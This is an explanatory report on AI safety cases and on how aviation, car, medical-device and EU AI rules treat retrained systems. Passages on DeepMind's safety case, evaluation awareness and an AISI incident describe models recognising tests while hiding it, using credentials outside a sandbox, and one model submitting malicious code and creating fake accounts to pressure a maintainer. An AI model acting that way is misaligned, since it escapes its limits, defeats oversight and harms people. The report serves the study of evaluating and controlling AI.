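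Some routes to harm require neither ability. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests a model in a badly configured environment that has powerful credentials and an open internet connection. The model finds the credentials and uses them outside the test. In DeepMind's argument, the model would have needed stealth to gain this access, but here a person supplied it.

The reviewers also thought the tests supported less than DeepMind claimed. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Another stealth test measured whether a model could sway people's decisions without detection, and current models succeeded 35 to 56 percent of the time. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on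 these tasks and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

### The missing engineering documents

A safety case for an aircraft or a car relies on other documents. The reviewers looked for equivalents of those documents in what DeepMind had published.

| Document | What it should settle | What DeepMind published |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | Whether the claim covers only the model, or also its tools, memory and monitors | Descriptions of the tested models and test environments |
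| Description of use | Who uses the model, for what, and with what access | The phrase "internal deployment" |
| Hazard log | The causes, consequences and severity of each hazard | Informal accounts of sabotage of code, research and decisions |
| Criticality level | How rigorous the evidence has to be | Nothing |
| Risk targets and residual risk | How much risk is tolerable, and how much remains | Nothing |
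| Limits of validity | Which changes would end the case | "Immediate successors" within four months |

The missing system definition affects the rest of the safety case. The reviewers' model of a typical deployment has eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the access controls and the people who approve changes. DeepMind's tests covered one of them, the language model. Memory that persists between sessions could supply knowledge that the model failed to work out in a single test. Software that links many harmless-looking steps could hide a plan that the model could not have hidden alone.

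Criticality, like an integrity level, determines how much evidence a claim needs. The reviewers considered how severe the harm could be, how exposed people would be to it and how well they could control it, much as car engineers do under ISO 26262. They judged the case highly critical, partly because "internal deployment" might include all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. If DeepMind meant only its own researchers, exposure would be lower, though the reviewers still considered it substantial.

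The four-month limit is better than none, but it would be better to specify the conditions that would end the safety case. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and planning ability, but developers work to improve both because they make a model more useful. An emergency brake does not have this problem, because its safety depends on recognising pedestrians and no one is trying to weaken that ability. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to name the changes that would end the case, such as a jump in ability, a new set of tools or a wider group of users.

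The reviewers acknowledged that DeepMind may have some of these documents but not have published them. They also judged the paper by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. They praised the paper's clear structure and its openness about its own weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

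The reviewers based their recommendations on what they had lacked. Developers should state which decision the case supports, define the system and its surroundings, provide the supporting documents, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. The organisation should be the named author, because it takes responsibility for the release. Trusted reviewers should be able to run tests themselves and see confidential evidence under controlled conditions, and the two sides should exchange several rounds of questions and answers. With closer contact, the reviewers could have sent this case back early and asked for the missing information before grading the evidence. The whole review took about four person-months, which is little effort for a check on a system that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

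### When a model can tell that it is in a test

DeepMind's reviewers objected that it had not ruled out sandbagging. The same difficulty affects behavioral tests and changes what developers can learn from a successful repair.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which software can run without affecting anything else. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in one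 of AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose the model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios. Then

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the model suspects a test in a share s of the test runs and never leaves the sandbox in those runs. Its rate in the remaining runs is then 3.1 percent divided by 1 − s. That is 6.2 percent if s is 50 percent, and 39 percent, the same as for Mythos 5, if s is 92 percent. In that extreme case, the model would have learned to recognise the test, and its behaviour in real use would not have improved.

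The extreme case is probably wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent in the same test and voiced suspicion less often, so suspicion alone does not easily explain the low rates. But a model can recognise an evaluation without saying so. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 percent and 11 percent.

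Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The estimates were 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model may behave better because it believes someone is watching, or worse because it believes that nothing it does has consequences.

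In an accident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI test with internet access, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, so a belief that the target was imaginary does not seem to explain them, unless the model did not believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays but wrote more often that they were in a test, the same ambiguous pattern as in the sandbox.

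Repeated repair makes the ambiguity worse. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in their tests, the training rewards recognising a test and behaving well there as much as it rewards behaving well everywhere, and both produce a low score. By the measure of evidence described earlier, a low score is then weak evidence of safety, because it is almost as likely if the model is dangerous in use as if it is safe. An image classifier does not have this problem, since it processes a test picture of a wheelchair user in the same way as one from the road. Its developers can check a repair with new pictures, whereas a language model's developers need tests that are new and that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

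Records of actual use avoid the problem if someone can detect misbehaviour in them. Companies now often use one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers may therefore need to rely more on barriers that work however the model behaves, such as withholding credentials from it.

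After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Developers should update a safety case in this way when they get new evidence, but without a number for either term, outsiders cannot judge whether the change was large enough.

### Borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without following its practices. In her view, they use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions or avoids speculative catastrophes. In safety engineering, the word means that the risk of harm from a system in a stated use stays below a level society has accepted. In 2025 she and Sarah Myers West called this substitution "safety revisionism" and argued that it lets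 companies set their own, weaker limits. Khlaaf had earlier proposed defining an operational design domain for each use of a general-purpose model, then analysing the hazards within it.

The DeepMind review gives her argument considerable support. The published safety case had claims, evidence and a diagram, but no criticality level or risk target, and it did not define the harm it ruled out. Her remedy works well for the tender system but less well for a model that thousands of engineers use for whatever they are working on. The developer could still limit the model's access and permissions, and analyse the hazards within those limits.

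People who write early safety cases reply that a partial case is useful because it exposes the gaps. AISI published sketches for this reason. Six outsiders were also able to find the premise on which the conclusion of DeepMind's paper depended, which they could not have done from a bare assurance that the model was safe. This is a good reason to publish a partial case as research, but not to approve a release on the basis of one. DeepMind left some doubt about whether it had done so, because it cited the case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the document that describes the model to the public.

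## How do regulators treat systems that keep changing?

Suppose the developers of an emergency brake have retrained its network to recognise wheelchair users at dusk, and want to install the new version in a million cars next week. A regulator could ask them to redo the whole safety argument, ask for evidence about the change alone, or ask for nothing unless the new version causes problems. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices take different approaches, and several are still writing the rules.

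### Aircraft: no learning in service

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules under which a certified AI system may not learn while operating. Developers retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change process, as the agency explains in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*. A network that adjusted its own weights in flight would soon differ from the one the agency had assessed, and two aircraft on different routes would end up with different software.

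The frozen version has to pass what EASA calls learning assurance, which adapts the development assurance of conventional aircraft software to a component that nobody wrote line by line. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, train the network and test it on separate data. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, says that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Learning assurance therefore moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

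EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by comparing options for a pilot. Level 2 systems take some decisions or actions themselves under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no real-time human intervention.

The agency's first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a concept paper that adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The paper is draft guidance, and its comment period ended in August.

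A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not yet appeared and that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any system that people cannot override before 2050.

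The industry standard that would support these rules is also unfinished. The joint committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324/ARP6983 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027. Even the finished standard may not help with the most critical functions, because the 2025 draft stopped at software level C, two grades below the strictest. EASA also wants to limit how critical the first AI systems can be.

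Developers who retrain a runway detector would therefore have to document the change and produce new evidence for whatever it affects. Retraining can alter every weight, so they may need new evidence for nearly everything. The detailed rules will largely determine whether a small retraining requires as much work as a new network.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The second demand, applied literally, would exclude most networks that process images. EASA asks for an explanation suited to the situation, which could mean telling the pilot when the detector is unreliable without explaining every weight. EASA's approach is more practical, but it gives investigators less information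 after an accident.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Car engineers have a standard for failures that occur when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases such as a camera that low sun blinds or a detector that has never learned to recognise a wheelchair. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

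| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car brakes for an adult on a crossing, and tests confirm it | The car misses wheelchair users at dusk, and the developers know |
| Unknown | The car would brake for a person on stilts, but nobody has checked | The car would miss a worker standing in a manhole, but nobody has checked |

Developers try to reduce the number of known and unknown unsafe cases until the residual risk is acceptable. They address known cases by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and driving.

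In incremental patching, discovering a failure moves the scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, and a successful repair makes it known and safe. But retraining can also change how the system handles scenarios nobody is checking, as when repairing the toy network made the car brake for a coat on a bicycle. After any retraining, the scenarios in the "known and safe" group are known to be safe only for the previous version.

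Suppose developers have 10,000 scenarios in that group, and an update breaks ten of them. If they rerun half the scenarios, they will find about five failures, and the rest will be unknown and unsafe. The developers would report one failure repaired and five regressions caught, but the car might be worse than before.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, extends this work to AI components. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, manage the data, analyse the component's errors and build an assurance argument, then monitor the component in use. As with ISO 21448, they set and justify their own targets. The two documents give engineers a shared method but set no numerical target for a regulator to check, and they have no legal force until a country adopts them.

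### American cars: sell first, recall later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with type approval in the European Union, where an authority must test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. A manufacturer can therefore install the wheelchair patch without first getting NHTSA's approval.

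A manufacturer has more legal duties if the patch repairs a safety defect. It must report the defect within five working days of deciding that it exists. It must also describe the remedy and notify owners. It then has to file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

That letter also shows how little the agency controls the timing. Waymo had restricted every affected car by 20 April, filed its report on 1 May, and NHTSA acknowledged it on 11 May. The cars had avoided risky roads for three weeks before the agency replied, which is an advantage of the American system.

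The school bus case showed the disadvantage. The fault came from an ordinary update, so no regulator reviewed it before release. Waymo then judged for itself that the repair worked, and NHTSA opened its query into the repair almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it. NHTSA can act on a bad patch under recall law, but usually only after the patch has failed on the road.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

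On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with various legal systems, including the United States. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185, because such regulations normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies member countries.

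The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). To show this, the manufacturer has to

- run a safety management system that auditors inspect
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- write a safety case
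- monitor the vehicles in use and report dangerous events
- record safety data in each vehicle

The rules set few numerical limits. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a system whose hazards nobody can list completely, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on how well an authority can judge a safety argument.

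Updates are harder to fit into the approval process. Under an older UN rule on software updates, Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must have a process for determining whether an update affects anything an authority has approved, and must return to the authority if it does. Retraining a pedestrian detector probably affects the approved driving system, while a change to the radio clearly doesn't. If the detector were retrained every week, returning to the authority each time would be slow.

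Governments are still discussing how to regulate systems that keep changing. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the drafting group's possible work items in May. It also reports that in October the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system". Authorities would assess how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to approve each model update again. Japan wants to examine end-to-end networks separately because their decisions are hard to reproduce and their failures are hard to trace to a cause.

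The Dutch proposal would make frequent repairs much easier. But it relies on a good process to produce a good network, and a record of careful work is much weaker evidence of quality for a network than for conventional software. The proposal would be stronger if the approved process included fixed tests that every version had to pass, and if the authority could see the results.

### Where the rules have and have not taken hold

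In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party, says the major car markets, including the United States, endorsed the regulation. Endorsement does not make it American law, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting a global regulation in whole or in part, and must give the UN a written reason if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its rules.

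NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and improvements after deployment. The public can comment until at least July 2027. China told the working party in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The European Union has regulated driverless vehicles one use at a time. Since 2022 it has allowed some of them, but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets technical rules that prepare for lifting this limit on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

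A car park is simple enough for specific tests. In one, testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve on a ramp, and the car has to stop. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. A system that cannot detect small children could therefore face an easier test, unless the authority uses its power to set stricter criteria or add scenarios. The operating manual must contain a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions in which the system works.

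### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress gave a firm legal basis to an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later changes that follow the plan need no new application.

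An early example is Caption Guidance, software that tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In one supporting study, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8 percent of patients. The FDA also required a protocol that sets out how the maker will test future changes and what size of change could affect safety.

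Current FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The examples below are hypothetical ones for software of this kind.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the network on scans from patients with obesity |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Use scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and release only if results stay within a set limit |
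| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Better guidance for one group could make it worse for another, so report each group separately |

The protocol matters most, because it fixes the test before the maker sees the result. Suppose 90 percent of scans with the current version are good enough for a diagnosis, and the protocol allows a new version to be at most 2 points worse. If the new version also scores 90 percent, the number of scans needed to rule out a larger fall with 95 percent confidence is about

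n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645/0.02)² ≈ 610

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors for a one-sided 95 percent limit. A hospital group could collect 610 scans fairly quickly, but a carmaker would struggle to collect that many real encounters with wheelchair users at dusk.

The maker also has to compare every version with the original to prevent a gradual decline, which statisticians call biocreep. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten updates that each lost one percentage point could all pass a large test, and the share of usable scans would fall from 90 to 80 percent. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a harmful version passes by luck. If that chance is 5 percent for each version, a maker that independently tests 20 harmful versions has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one pass.

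It is harder to find out how well the plans work than to confirm that they exist. The FDA's public database records new authorisations, but a change within an approved plan doesn't need one. The number of plans shows how many makers want the option, but little about how often they use it or whether patients benefit.

A plan is also less useful for unforeseen hazards, because a manufacturer can promise to retrain on more scans of a known kind but cannot describe a repair for a problem nobody has identified. An equivalent plan for the emergency brake could cover retraining on new pictures of any road user already in the requirements. If those requirements covered only upright people, as SMIRK's did, the wheelchair patch would fall outside the plan and need a new review, which is probably the right result.

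### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. In many cases the provider can do this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

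When a system continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documents. A provider could therefore plan to retrain a job-screening program on new applications within stated limits. Using the same program to choose whom to dismiss would change its purpose and require a new assessment. Many repairs fall between these cases, and the provider is usually the first to judge whether an unforeseen patch affects compliance.

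These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. This spares providers from reassessing old systems all at once, but also gives them a reason to prefer small patches to a redesign.

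The Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation's own rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications that suit aviation.

### What counts as proof that a patch is safe?

The regimes differ most in what a manufacturer must do before a patch reaches users:

| Regime | Before first use | Before a patch goes out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal | Learning assurance and approval | A documented change, with new evidence for what it affects |
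| US rules for cars | The maker certifies compliance with vehicle standards | No approval; a recall report if the patch repairs a safety defect |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audit, safety case and approval | The maker decides whether the patch affects the approval, and returns to the authority if it does |
| FDA, with a change plan | Review of the device and the plan | The new version passes the tests in the plan |
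| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment | A new assessment only for a substantial modification |

The FDA's approach is the clearest for planned changes, because the agency and the manufacturer know in advance what result would count as failure. The UN and AI Act rules leave more to the manufacturer's judgement when it most wants to release the patch. EASA's draft rules are the most cautious about learning, but nobody has yet tested them on a network that needs frequent repair.

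None of the regimes has a general rule that developers must test a patch both on related failures they held out and on cases that worked before. However, the FDA could approve a protocol that includes both tests, and a UN authority could look for them in the safety case.

Most of the regimes also expect monitoring after release, which can reveal a regression sooner if it includes near misses. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested possible indicators on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By tracking this distance, developers could notice a rise in close following after an update before anyone is hurt. They would still miss failures that don't affect following distance, such as driving smoothly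 past a stopped school bus.

### How much checking is reasonable?

In the United States, the main disagreement over the UN rules is about who checks the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the American market, supports adopting the global regulation but opposes review before deployment. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth required, and that the text includes no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. It also warns that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the updates that improve a system. It wants manufacturers to be able to make small changes to an operational design domain without full recertification.

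The Alliance also objects to the standard itself. Nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver, and NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data and methods for such performance standards did not yet exist. The Alliance argues that a requirement to cover every "reasonably foreseeable" scenario, without guidance on how many are enough, could lead to endless testing. Manufacturers also fear that their safety analyses could be used against them in American courts, which might discourage engineers from writing down doubts.

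Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, agrees that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria, but it wants NHTSA to require independent assessment because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It supports a continuing safety case because updates can make an old one out of date. It also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, whether a car was outside its operational design domain and whether a remote assistant took part. In its January 2026 survey, 89 percent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

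The Alliance is right that regulators cannot examine every update as thoroughly as outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case. That review took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. Repeating it for every weekly update would require about 17 full-time reviewers per company, which a large company could afford. The delay is the bigger problem, since 13 more versions would be waiting by the time the first review ended.

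The alternative, checking documents and enforcing the rules mainly after deployment, is close to the arrangement under which Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair. Regulators could treat urgent restrictions differently from the return to normal service. A company that finds a dangerous fault should be able to take its cars off the affected roads at once, as Waymo did with floods. Before the company lifts the restriction, an independent tester could check the repaired version on streets, with buses and in lighting that the developers did not choose. The review would delay the return to those roads, but the repair could still reach the rest of the fleet.
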